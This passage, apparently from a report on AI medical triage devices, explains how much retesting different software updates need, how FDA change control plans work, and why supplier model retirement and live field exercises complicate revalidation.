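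How much to retest depends on how much the update could change. A new screen layout needs to be checked with users but requires no new triage cases, as long as the data reaching the model stay the same. A change to the instructions given to a language model requires the paired test in every class, even if the developer meant to improve only one. Replacing the underlying model requires repeating the whole plan, including the event scenarios, unless there is strong evidence that the new model is no worse.

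FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can agree on some updates with the agency in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Such a plan works poorly when another company controls the model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that a supplier may update its technology after the device is on sale. A developer can ask for a fixed version, as Verily used in its test, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. The developer has to test the replacement before the old version is retired or withdraw the product.

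Evidence from live exercises is the hardest to renew after a software update. Testers can rerun 153 computer-generated events overnight, and they can feed recorded sensor data from an exercise into the new version. But the medics in the recording were responding to the old version's tags, so the developer has to run another exercise to find out how they would respond to the new ones.
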